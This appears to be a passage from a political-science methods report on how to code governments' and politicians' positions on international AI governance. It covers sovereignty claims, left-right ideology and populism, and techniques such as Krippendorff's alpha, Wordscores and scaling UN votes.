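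China makes all three claims. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September 2026 that every country has the right to choose its own AI technology, products and services. According to Xinhua, he also called for the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and for developing countries to have more say. Xi Jinping urged self-reliance in AI in April 2025, especially in chips and basic software. China Daily's *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide* (2024) quotes Fu opposing both governance by a few countries and the imposition of rules on others. A central role for the UN is compatible with a strict rule against interference as long as the UN works by consensus, because no state then has to accept a rule it dislikes.

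The European Union's AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that sell AI systems in the EU. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how such rules spread to other countries, a process that the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels Effect". It cites critics who think that copies of European law may not suit the economies, social norms and enforcement capacity of poorer countries. European officials can answer that nobody forces a company to sell in Europe or a parliament to copy its laws, but a Kenyan developer who needs European customers must still follow rules that no Kenyan voted on.

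The EU wants more self-reliance too. The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 proposed large computing centres called gigafactories and aimed to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. The centres will probably need American chips for some time.

India wants both global standards and its own AI models. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for collective efforts to establish governance and standards, and said governance must also ensure access for the Global South. His government subsidises computing power for Indian developers and pays for models trained in Indian languages. India hosted the next summit a year later. According to NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute thought India was the country that most confidently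 refused to see AI as a race between the United States and China.

The African Union released a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji describe it as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding regional agreement. The strategy calls for African infrastructure, skills and research, and it covers risks that European law treats as secondary, such as electronic waste, data centres' water use and the loss of indigenous knowledge. Self-reliance is a distant goal. Attaf told the Security Council that Africa has 18% of the world's people but 1% of its capacity to store and process data. Sierra Leone's minister reaffirmed the Union's position in the September 2025 debate and said that African states had called for multilateral action on AI that March.

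The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) leaves AI rules to its members. Its 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics is voluntary, as is the supplement on generative AI that its digital ministers published in January 2025, so each government can adapt or ignore them.

The table lists each actor's claims about AI and then a score based on its conduct in other fields. Confidence in the scores is medium because each one summarizes a long and mixed record.

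| Actor | Freedom from outside rules | Self-reliance | Equal voice | Score | Evidence from outside AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes, but discourages it in partners | Not a demand | 1 | Sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court, withdrawal from many UN bodies |
| China | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | Rejection of the 2016 ruling on the South China Sea |
| European Union | Not a general principle | Yes | Not a main demand | 3 | Members obey majority votes and a common court |
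| India | No position found | Yes | Yes | 1 | Refusal to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the International Criminal Court |
| African Union | No | Yes | Yes | 2 | Legal right to intervene in a member state over genocide or war crimes |
| ASEAN | Yes, for each member | No position found | No position found | 1 | Charter based on non-interference and consensus |

The African Union's score needs a note because the Union has never used its right to intervene by force against a member's will, and its founding treaty also forbids members to interfere in each other's affairs. The EU's 3 describes how much authority its members accept from the EU. The EU itself is less willing to accept an authority above it. In 2008, its highest court ruled that European measures carrying out UN Security Council sanctions must still respect the EU's own fundamental rights. A 2 is probably better for predicting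 whether the EU would obey a global AI body.

The United States and China have the same score but disagree about the UN's role in AI. The scale misses this difference because China gives up very little sovereignty in a UN process based on consensus. The dimension can be tested on other proposals. If the score is informative, China should be much less enthusiastic about those that include majority votes or intrusive inspections.

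A low score also doesn't rule out voluntary cooperation. The first Trump administration endorsed international AI principles in 2019 and helped found a global partnership on AI in 2020, according to CSIS, although it was already imposing sanctions on the International Criminal Court's prosecutor. In February 2026, the United States joined China, the EU and every G7 country in endorsing the Delhi summit's declaration, according to Brookings, an American think tank. The US delegation also used the summit to reject global governance of AI. The dimension should therefore predict attitudes to binding limits better than signatures on declarations.

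### Who takes part, and Guterres's call

The best-known evidence for the equal-voice claim comes from "Governing AI for Humanity", the September 2024 report by the UN advisory body that proposed the scientific panel. The report compared seven prominent non-UN initiatives, including the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries took part in all of them, and 118 took part in none.

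The second figure is more informative than the first. One of the seven initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only G7 members could have joined all seven. But the 118 states make up about 61% of the UN's 193 members, and most are developing countries. In *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Natorski (2025) finds it paradoxical that so few states take part when governments, companies and international organisations have adopted hundreds of guides and principles.

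These countries lost influence but little freedom by being left out, since nearly all of the initiatives were voluntary. The finding shows that "the international community" often meant a minority of states, but not that the 118 want binding limits. Participation and interest have both widened since then. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, compared with five in 2022.

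António Guterres used the equal-voice argument when he asked in November 2026 for a global framework within a year. He argued in Barbados that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)). He suggested that states start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that accountability must also extend to the companies, as it does in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, Xinhua reported.

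His proposal would limit states' freedom to some extent, because common baselines and independent oversight mean little if each state judges itself. He asked for a binding instrument on autonomous weapons but didn't say that this framework should be legally binding. His call fits a score of 1 on support for binding limits on frontier AI until he is more specific. The deadline is also ambitious, since governments took eleven months to get from the advisory body's report to a resolution on a panel and a dialogue that have no power.

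At the same summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. According to Xinhua, she also reported that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. The two demands are compatible if common rules cover only the most powerful models and leave everything else to each country.

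### One Global South or several

Diplomats and journalists often describe developing countries as if they had one position on AI. At the Security Council in 2025, they had several:

- Panama's foreign minister called an international regulatory framework an urgent need and complained that private developers escape public scrutiny.
- Pakistan's defence minister wanted to prohibit applications without meaningful human control, and to anchor governance in the UN.
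- Algeria's foreign minister put sovereignty over data first, and said that Africa refused to be a "lab rat" for new technologies.
- Somalia's president asked for global standards, but also for regional AI programmes to prevent "digital colonialism".

Academic labels are just as broad. Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" for countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced economic marginalisation, and they count China as an exception to many of the patterns they describe. They define the term by history and inequality and did not intend it to predict how countries would vote on inspections.

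The label "Global South" has some basis, because the countries do negotiate together. At the launch of the Global Dialogue, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, and asked for action on gaps in infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. The group's members largely agree on access to computing power and representation in negotiations, and a coder can expect them to support each other on these issues.

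The coalition's governments agree much less about what the rules should forbid, so each needs its own entry, with its coalition membership in a note. Copying one joint statement into 130 entries would lead a statistical test to count a single text as 130 independent observations, making its results look far more certain than they were.

### Cosmopolitan language as a bid for influence

Powerful actors can have self-interested reasons to speak for humanity. Fu Cong called AI the common wealth of all humankind in a speech where he also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai that China proposed. CSIS interprets China's support for the UN as a way to gain influence at America's expense. In Delhi, Kratsios presented a programme to export American AI, then ended his speech by promising a revolution "to the benefit of all mankind". Guterres, too,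 is asking for a process in which the UN, his own organisation, would have a central part.

The suspicion is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how to score anyone. CSIS also finds that China took broadly the same line at Bletchley, in earlier UN negotiations and in Paris, so Beijing did not invent its position when the United States walked away, though a government that had consistently sought influence would look just as consistent. Even if China's motives are selfish, a poor country can still benefit from getting training and a seat in Shanghai.

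Insincere language can also constrain the speaker. Some EU members had little to gain from admitting eastern European states but let them in anyway. The political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig argued that these governments had praised a united, democratic Europe for so long that they could not openly oppose enlargement without embarrassment. Similarly, a government that has spent years calling for developing countries to have more say could find it hard to oppose inspections it dislikes if those countries propose them.

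The score should depend on what an actor accepts when a principle goes against its interests. China asks for a greater voice for smaller states but keeps its veto in the Security Council, as do the other four permanent members. In an October 2025 statement, American diplomats rejected UN control of AI but asked every UN member to hold violators of arms control treaties accountable. Both governments favour outside authority mainly where it restrains somebody else, which fits a score of 1. If either offered to let foreign inspectors into its own weapons laboratories, or to obey a court ruling it had fought, that would be good evidence for a higher score.

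## Testing left-right ideology and populism as a dimension

Most people already know roughly where a politician stands from left to right, and looking up a party is much faster than scoring five dimensions. If left-right position predicted support for binding limits, coders could save a lot of work by using it instead. It could also be added as a sixth dimension if it predicted something the other five miss.

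"Left" and "right" each cover positions on at least two questions. Economic left-right is about how much the state should tax, regulate and own. Social conservatism is about whether politics should protect religion, the family and established ways of life. Populists can be on either side of both. The political scientist Cas Mudde defined populism in 2004 as an ideology that divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the will of the people. He called it "thin-centred" because it implies little about most policies until a politician combines it with another ideology, such as socialism or nationalism.

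| Political question | What it suggests about AI at home | What it suggests about international rules |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left-right | The left wants regulation or public ownership, and the right resists both | Little, since a left-wing government can regulate on its own |
| Social conservatism | Limits on chatbots for children, protection for families and local communities | Little, since these are mostly matters for national law |
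| Populism | Distrust of whoever the speaker thinks the elite is | Depends on whether the elite means AI executives or UN officials |

### The Senate's 99–1 vote

In 2025, Republicans tried to use a budget bill to stop American states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas was the main champion of the moratorium, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement*. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state laws made it harder for American companies to compete with China. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

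Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed with Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. After that deal collapsed, she joined Republican Susan Collins and Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey in proposing to remove the moratorium (Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025)). The Senate voted 99 to 1 for their proposal on 1 July.

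Blackburn and Cantwell led the same side for different reasons. Blackburn told the Senate that the states were the ones protecting both children online and entertainers whose voices and faces AI can copy, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*. Cantwell had called the compromise "another giveaway to tech companies", as quoted in IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Cantwell's argument is familiar on the economic left, while Blackburn's appeals to social conservatives and Nashville's music industry.

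The Senate vote exaggerates how much the senators agreed. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that Cruz voted against his own plan once he had clearly lost. A coder who relied on the vote would give Cruz and Cantwell the same position on state AI laws. The House vote exaggerates how much the parties disagreed. Nearly all House Republicans voted for the budget bill when it included a moratorium, but they were also voting on taxes and spending. Neither vote is good evidence of whether ideology predicts views on AI, and neither concerned other countries.

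### Camps on the American right

Republicans disagree about AI more than their votes suggest. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes three camps.

The sceptics come mostly from the religious and populist right. They fear that AI will destroy jobs, harm children and give a few companies enormous power. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida are prominent examples. Many sceptics draw on Christian social thought, and they welcomed *Magnifica humanitas*, the Pope's encyclical on the dangers of AI. They also remember how factory closures damaged American towns from the 1980s onwards.

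The techno-optimists, such as David Sacks and Marc Andreessen, expect AI to bring medical cures and rapid growth, and many think the United States is in a race with China. They are the smallest camp but have had the most influence on the Trump administration.

Most elected Republicans belong to a third camp, which is pro-business but has no strong views on AI. They usually side with the techno-optimists and make easy concessions to voters, such as asking data centres to pay more for electricity.

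Views on foreign policy don't follow the three camps. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, want American companies to be able to sell advanced chips to China, but the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute, think tanks otherwise friendly to AI, oppose such sales. Even on economic questions such as government stakes in AI companies, the magazine finds supporters and opponents among both the sceptics and the techno-optimists.

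### Bannon and Sanders

On 15 September 2026, Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke one after the other at a Future of Life Institute event in Washington. Bannon helped run Donald Trump's 2016 campaign and now hosts the podcast *War Room*. Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who aligns with the Democrats, is the best-known populist on the American left.

Sanders and Bannon described the danger in similar terms. Sanders said that AI smarter than humans would escape human control, with potentially catastrophic consequences. Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) report in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* that Bannon praised Sanders's summary of the risk and spoke of "the bottomless pit abyss of the downside". Both fit a score of 2 for perceived catastrophic risk, though confidence in Bannon's score should be low because his remark is vague.

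Sanders and Bannon also blamed the same people. Sanders complained that a handful of the richest people in the world make nearly all the decisions about AI. Bannon said that the companies wanted the public to carry the risks while they kept the gains. In November 2025, he had said of AI executives, "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything", according to Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector*.

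Bannon's distrust has led him to support a lot of regulation. In May 2026, he and more than 60 other Trump allies asked the president to require testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop: 60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). Few people would have predicted this from his economic views, since he promised the "deconstruction of the administrative state" as Trump's chief strategist in February 2017.

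Sanders and Bannon disagree about China. Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem" of AI from the Chinese Communist Party before regulating AI at home (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

Sanders has put his position into a bill with Representative Greg Casar of Texas. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written safety rules. It would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, according to Sanders and Casar in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Cappelletti (2026) writes in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled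 Congress.

Both men support export controls, but for different purposes. A separate bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would withhold advanced chips from any country without laws to protect people from AI, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. China could qualify by passing such laws, but that would not satisfy Bannon, who objects to the Chinese Communist Party itself.

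Hawley, another figure on the right, shares Bannon's combination of strict rules at home and isolation from China. In January 2025, he introduced a bill to cut off American trade and research cooperation with China on AI. That September, he and a Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, proposed making developers submit their most advanced systems to a federal testing programme.

Sanders scores 4 on support for binding limits because he wants a treaty now. Bannon's entry is "no position found". His proposal to cut China off would make a treaty with China very unlikely, but he might still accept limits that the United States agreed with its allies.

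The evidence for Bannon's and Sanders's attitudes to outside authority has to come from other fields. In the same 2017 speech, Bannon celebrated American withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, for restoring the country's sovereignty, and looked forward to bilateral deals instead. That fits a 1 on the scale from sovereignty to cosmopolitanism. Sanders opposed the same agreement, partly because it would have let foreign companies challenge national laws before international tribunals. But in 2024 he backed the International Criminal Court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders, so a 2 fits him better. Both scores deserve low confidence.

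Trump is also a populist, but he disagrees with both of them about the danger. Shepard and Birnbaum report that he dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" the day before the Washington event. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) describes him as about as committed to AI as a politician could be. When Trump attacks an elite over AI, he usually targets "globalists" and the left, whereas Bannon targets the companies. Recording only that all three are populists would miss the most important difference between them.

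### Data centres on the ballot

The strongest evidence that left and right can unite against AI companies comes from local votes on data centres. Of the 41 measures on the ballot on 3 November 2026, 40 went against the industry. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have helped or endorsed the industry (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments.

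Earlier votes in 2026 went the same way, bringing the total to 46 of 47 measures by 13 November (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

Gage calls the November results a victory for the "populist horseshoe", meaning that the far left and far right are moving towards each other. That is plausible, but the ballots don't record anyone's party. If Trump voters make up 65% of a town and everyone else votes for a ban, it passes with the support of just 24% of the Trump voters, because 0.24 × 65 = 15.6, and 35 + 15.6 = 50.6. A ban can therefore pass in a conservative town with only a minority of its conservatives in favour. Residents are also more likely to force a vote where they are already angry, so the 41 places aren't a fair sample of the country.

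The voters' reasons matter even more for international questions. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution. A person with those concerns may be content for the company to build in the next county or in another country, whereas limits on frontier AI would have to apply wherever the company went.

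### Parties outside the United States

In Europe, left-right position is a poor guide to which politicians want common rules on AI. The European Parliament adopted the EU's AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The centre-right, socialist, liberal and green groups together held about 490 seats, so even if all their members voted yes, about thirty votes must have come from further left, further right or members outside any group. We can infer little from the vote about how populist parties see AI, because these additional supporters could have had many reasons for backing the law.

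National leaders offer clearer examples. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, leads a nationalist party that many researchers classify as populist. In September 2023, she told the UN General Assembly that AI needed global governance mechanisms to keep it within ethical limits. Her government signed the Paris summit's declaration in February 2025. Britain's centre-left Labour government declined to sign, as did the United States, but said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

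Someone guessing from ideology alone would probably have got both governments wrong. These are only two cases, and signing a non-binding declaration is easy. But Meloni's speech shows that a right-wing nationalist can ask for global rules on AI, so it is risky to treat Trump's or Bannon's views as typical of right-wing populists everywhere.

### Why polls disagree about party

Some surveys of ordinary voters find conservatives more favourable to AI than liberals, while others find almost no difference, according to The American Conservative. In 2025, the Pew Research Center found that about half of both Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Local officials surveyed by Hatz and colleagues were further apart on regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment found that ideology had little effect.

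A Politico poll in September 2026, summarised in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026), suggests how these results could fit together. Sixty-three per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to reduce that risk by slowing down if it meant falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

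Question wording can create a partisan gap even if both parties fear AI equally. Suppose that 63% of each party's voters are worried, and that nobody else wants to slow down. If 70% of the worried Democrats but only 40% of the worried Republicans would accept falling behind China, support for slowing down is

0.63 × 0.70 = 44% among Democrats

0.63 × 0.40 = 25% among Republicans

A question about danger would show no gap, while one that mentions China would show a gap of 19 points. (Only the 63% comes from the poll, and Goddard gives no breakdown of it by party.)

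Voters may also copy their leaders. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that people who follow politics closely are the most likely to adopt the views of their own party's leaders, so they polarise most when the parties' leaders disagree. Republican voters currently hear Trump call the danger a hoax and Bannon call for government approval of models, which might keep the gap small. The gap could grow if Trump's view prevails in the party. The Politico poll can't show whether this has begun, because it came out only two days after Trump's "hoax" posts.

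Cues could also explain why Republicans in Pew's 2025 research were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (54% to 36%), even though Republicans usually like regulation less. Trump was president, and many people may have answered based on their opinion of him. The gap could reverse under a Democratic president even if nobody's views on AI changed.

An average across countries can hide such effects. If right-wing voters were ten points less favourable to international rules in one country and ten points more favourable in another, pooling equal samples from the two would show no effect. "Left" and "right" also mean different things in Brazil, India and Germany. Lundgren and Tallberg's result is good evidence against a general effect of ideology, but it doesn't rule out a strong effect in the United States, especially after a year in which AI became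 a much bigger political issue there.

A survey experiment could test whether question wording or cues from politicians better explain the partisan gap. Researchers could ask people whether they support a treaty, mentioning China to a random half and, separately, telling a random half what Trump thinks of it. Wording would be the better explanation if the gap grew only when the question mentioned China, and cues would be the better explanation if it grew when people heard Trump's view.

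### Whether ideology adds anything

Left-right ideology is worth adding as a sixth dimension only if it predicts differences in stance between actors who score the same on the other five. Comparing Sanders and Bannon can't test this, because they also differ in their attitudes to outside authority and probably in how likely they think China is to keep a deal. A better test would compare many pairs of politicians, one left-wing and one right-wing, who both fear catastrophe, trust verification and accept international courts. If the right-wing politicians still opposed a treaty more often, ideology would explain some of the variation that the other five dimensions don't.

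Until someone finds that pattern, coders should leave left-right ideology and populism out of the profile. They should still note an American politician's party, because it may help predict how that politician votes when party leaders take a firm line. For a populist, they should also note which elite that person blames. A populist who blames AI companies may support domestic licensing, but the coder still has to find out that person's views on China and foreign inspectors.

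## Coding governments from strategies, statements and votes

A leader's party is a poor guide to what a government wants from an AI agreement, so coders have to examine what governments write and how they vote. There is plenty of material. By the end of 2025, 95 countries had published a national AI strategy. At the UN's general debate in September 2026, more delegations talked about AI than about climate change or human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). But officials produced almost none of this material to answer coders' questions, and careless coders can confidently misclassify governments.

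The work has six steps:

1. Choose the texts by a rule fixed in advance.
2. Write the codebook, which defines what earns each code.
3. Have two people code the same texts without consulting each other.
4. Measure how much they agree beyond what chance would produce.
5. Scale the results, which means combining many codes, words or votes into one position.
6. Check that position against evidence that played no part in producing it.

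### Choosing the texts

Coders have to set the rule for selecting texts before they score any government, because someone who picks texts afterwards can find a quotation to support almost any score. The rule should cover the kind of document, the period, the languages and who counts as speaking for the government.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy | Domestic priorities, in enough detail to compare countries | Views on international limits, military plans, disputes between ministries |
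| UN speech | What a government wants other governments to hear | What it would give up to get it |
| Summit declaration | Who accepts a shared text on a given date | Who wanted it stronger or weaker, and why others refused to sign |
| Vote | A choice by many states on the same text | Whether a state objected to the content, the sponsor or the procedure |

Speeches are easy to miss because governments often speak through a group. In February 2026, Cyprus welcomed the UN's scientific panel on behalf of the EU and fifteen other countries, including Norway, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). A coder who searched only for Norwegian speeches could have entered "no position found" for Norway.

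### What national strategies have in common

In the largest recent study of this kind, *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026), Faveri and Bhasin searched for a strategy from each of 205 countries, including some outside the UN. To qualify, a document had to be strictly about AI and cover the whole country. They left out strategies that were not public or not in English, which gave them 74 national strategies and three regional ones, from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

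Faveri and Bhasin first looked for recurring goals, approaches and principles in the strategies, and built their codebook from these. They then reread each document and coded each item 1 if it was present and 0 if it was absent. They also copied the words that justified each code into a spreadsheet, a practice worth copying when coding governments because it lets readers check each decision.

Some items turned up almost everywhere. Support for national AI research appears in 71 of the 74 national strategies, so knowing that a country supports it reveals almost nothing about how that country differs from others. For a yes/no item that appears in a share p of the texts, the variance is

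p(1 − p)

which is greatest, at 0.25, when half the texts include the item. For AI research and for human rights goals, which appear in 23 strategies, it is

(71/74) × (3/74) ≈ 0.04

(23/74) × (51/74) ≈ 0.21

The difference also shows in how often only one of two randomly drawn strategies includes the item.

| Item | Strategies, out of 74 | Variance | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | 71 | 0.04 | 8% |
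| Ethical AI use | 68 | 0.07 | 15% |
| Build national capacity | 61 | 0.14 | 29% |
| Become an AI leader | 59 | 0.16 | 33% |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 | 0.21 | 43% |
| National security as a goal | 15 | 0.16 | 33% |

High variance is a reason to test an item, but it doesn't show that the item is relevant. A government can promise to respect human rights and still refuse any outside limit on its AI companies. The study doesn't cover whether the human rights item helps to predict support for binding limits.

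The low figure for national security partly results from how Faveri and Bhasin chose their texts. They suggest that governments may cover security in separate strategies, and they excluded documents about a single sector, such as the Canadian defence department's document on AI. A 0 therefore means that the item is missing from the coded document, and the government may well have a position on it elsewhere.

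The 74 strategies come from fewer than 74 countries, because Faveri and Bhasin counted an updated strategy as an additional one. Fifty-one of them, including 18 from 2019, appeared in 2022 or earlier, when few governments were thinking about limits on frontier AI. Only five date from 2025. Coders who want a government's current stance should use its latest strategy.

In the regional comparison, African strategies followed the African Union's priorities more closely than European ones followed the EU's. Faveri and Bhasin think this may be because many African governments have few AI policy staff and use the Union's text as a template. If so, ten similar strategies are weaker evidence of agreement than ten written independently. EU members gave less attention to diversity and inclusion than the European Commission did, so the Commission's strategy can't substitute for theirs.

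### Writing the codebook and measuring agreement

Building a codebook from the texts, as Faveri and Bhasin did, is a good way to discover what governments write about. It works less well for scoring the five dimensions, because a strategy may never mention inspections or treaties. Coders who already know their questions should write the anchors first and then test them on a few texts left out of the final analysis.

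Each codebook entry needs a definition, an example that qualifies and a near miss that doesn't. For the entry "accepts foreign inspection of AI developers", a promise to admit auditors from an international body qualifies, while a promise to "deepen international dialogue on AI safety" is a near miss. Without the near miss, one coder will probably apply the entry more loosely than the other.

Two people should then code the same texts separately. Faveri and Bhasin mention no second coder when they describe their procedure, so it is hard to know how much their counts depend on one reader's judgement. Support for research is easy to recognise, but two careful people could disagree about what counts as a commitment to "ethical AI use".

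The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of texts to which both coders gave the same code. This can be misleading because they would sometimes agree by luck. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for that:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

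For example, two coders each read ten speeches and record whether the speaker accepts foreign inspection. Both enter "yes" for four speeches and "no" for another four. They disagree on the last two, with each coder entering "yes" for one of them. They agree on 80% of the speeches, so the observed disagreement is 0.20.

Between them they have made twenty codes, ten of which are "yes". If someone drew two of the twenty at random, the chance of getting one "yes" and one "no" would be

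(2 × 10 × 10) / (20 × 19) ≈ 0.526

so alpha is

1 − 0.20/0.526 ≈ 0.62

Krippendorff recommended relying on codes with an alpha of at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. These coders' alpha is below both thresholds, despite their 80% agreement.

The correction for chance matters most for items that nearly every text includes. Suppose the coders again agree on eight speeches out of ten, but this time they code all eight "yes". Eighteen of the twenty codes are now "yes", so the expected disagreement falls to about 0.19 and alpha is −0.06, which means the coders agree no more often than they would by chance. An item like support for AI research barely separates governments, and coders need almost perfect agreement on it to show that they can recognise the exceptions.

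Ten speeches are also too few. With one disagreement instead of two, alpha would be about 0.81, and with three it would be about 0.42, so a single hasty reading can decide whether the codebook passes. Fifty or a hundred texts would give a more stable estimate. For dimensions scored from 0 to 4, coders should use the version of alpha for ordered scores, which counts a disagreement between 0 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 4.

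If alpha is low, the coders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the unclear entries and then code a fresh set of texts, because recoding the old set would only show that they remember the discussion. The codes can still be wrong when alpha is high. If both coders treat every "no" vote at the UN as opposition to the UN, they will agree perfectly and make the same mistakes.

### Scaling speeches

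Once the codes are reliable, researchers often want to place many governments on one scale. The best-known collection of speeches for this is the UN General Debate Corpus, which Alexander Baturo, Niheer Dasandi and Slava Mikhaylov published in 2017. Its first version contained more than 7,000 speeches from 1970 onwards. The speeches are unusually easy to compare because nearly every government speaks once a year, on the same occasion and for a similar length of time.

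One way to scale them is Wordscores, a method that Michael Laver, Kenneth Benoit and John Garry introduced in 2003. The researcher picks two or more reference speeches with known positions, and a program gives each word a score according to where it appears. Suppose that one reference speech scores 0 and uses "consensus" eight times per thousand words, while the other scores 4 and uses it twice. The score for "consensus" is

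(8 × 0 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 0.8

If "inspection" appears once per thousand words in the first speech and nine times in the second, its score is 3.6. A new speech that contains "consensus" three times and "inspection" once, and no other scored words, gets the average:

(3 × 0.8 + 3.6) / 4 = 1.5

The method is quick and requires no knowledge of the language, but it doesn't account for how the speaker uses a word. "We will never accept inspection" raises the score as much as "we demand inspection". "Sovereignty" is a particularly bad word to score, because American and Algerian ministers have used it at the Security Council for opposite purposes.

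General debate speeches also cover wars, debt, climate and other subjects, so a program that scales whole speeches will mostly reflect those. Coders should extract the passages on AI first, but that may leave only two or three sentences per country, and almost nothing in most years before 2023. Coding the passages by hand is therefore usually better than scaling them.

### Scaling votes and sponsorship

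Votes are easier to scale because every state responds to the same text. The usual method estimates a position x for each state. For each vote, it also estimates the position c at which a state would be equally likely to vote either way, and a number b for how sharply the vote divides states. In a simple version without abstentions, the chance that a state votes "yes" is

1 / (1 + e^(−b(x − c)))

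With b = 2 and c = 0, a state at 1 has an 88% chance of voting "yes" and a state at −1 has a 12% chance. If b is close to zero, the vote provides no information about the states' positions. A nearly unanimous vote provides little. In November 2025, for example, the UN's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions, adopted a text on consumer product safety by 171 votes to 2, with one abstention (United Nations, 2025). That vote only separates two or three states from the rest, as the AI research item does for strategies.

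In 2017, Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten estimated states' positions from decades of UN General Assembly votes. Their scale mainly measures how far governments support the American-led liberal order. Such a scale will probably predict many votes on AI, but for reasons that may have little to do with AI.

The UN has still held too few votes on AI to support a separate scale, and those votes don't all measure the same thing. In 2025, Russia, North Korea, Burundi, Israel and the United States voted against a resolution on military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. A year later, Russia and North Korea sponsored a draft on the UN's role in civilian AI. Scoring both on one scale would make the two governments look inconsistent, when they may want the UN to discuss economic development but not interfere with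 their armed forces.

Another text that year dealt with the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems. It passed the First Committee, which handles disarmament, by 118 votes to 9, the United Nations reported. The opponents included France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, all of which have nuclear weapons. The vote seems to reflect whether states have nuclear weapons more than their views on AI governance.

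Repeated votes are more useful. The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024, then opposed the 2025 text because it might lead to a "global governance regime". The two texts were similar, so most of the difference probably comes from the change of administration in Washington. Votes on single paragraphs also help, because they isolate the words that a government dislikes. In 2025, delegations in the First Committee asked for 160 votes on whole drafts or parts of them. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) collects the results and the governments' explanations.

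Sponsorship provides some evidence of a government's stance even when a text passes without a vote. But sponsoring requires little of a government, so a long list of sponsors barely distinguishes their stances. The sponsors of a 2024 United Nations draft resolution on AI capacity-building included Canada, France, Germany and Japan, as well as Belarus, Myanmar and Russia. A short list is more useful because most governments chose not to sponsor the text.

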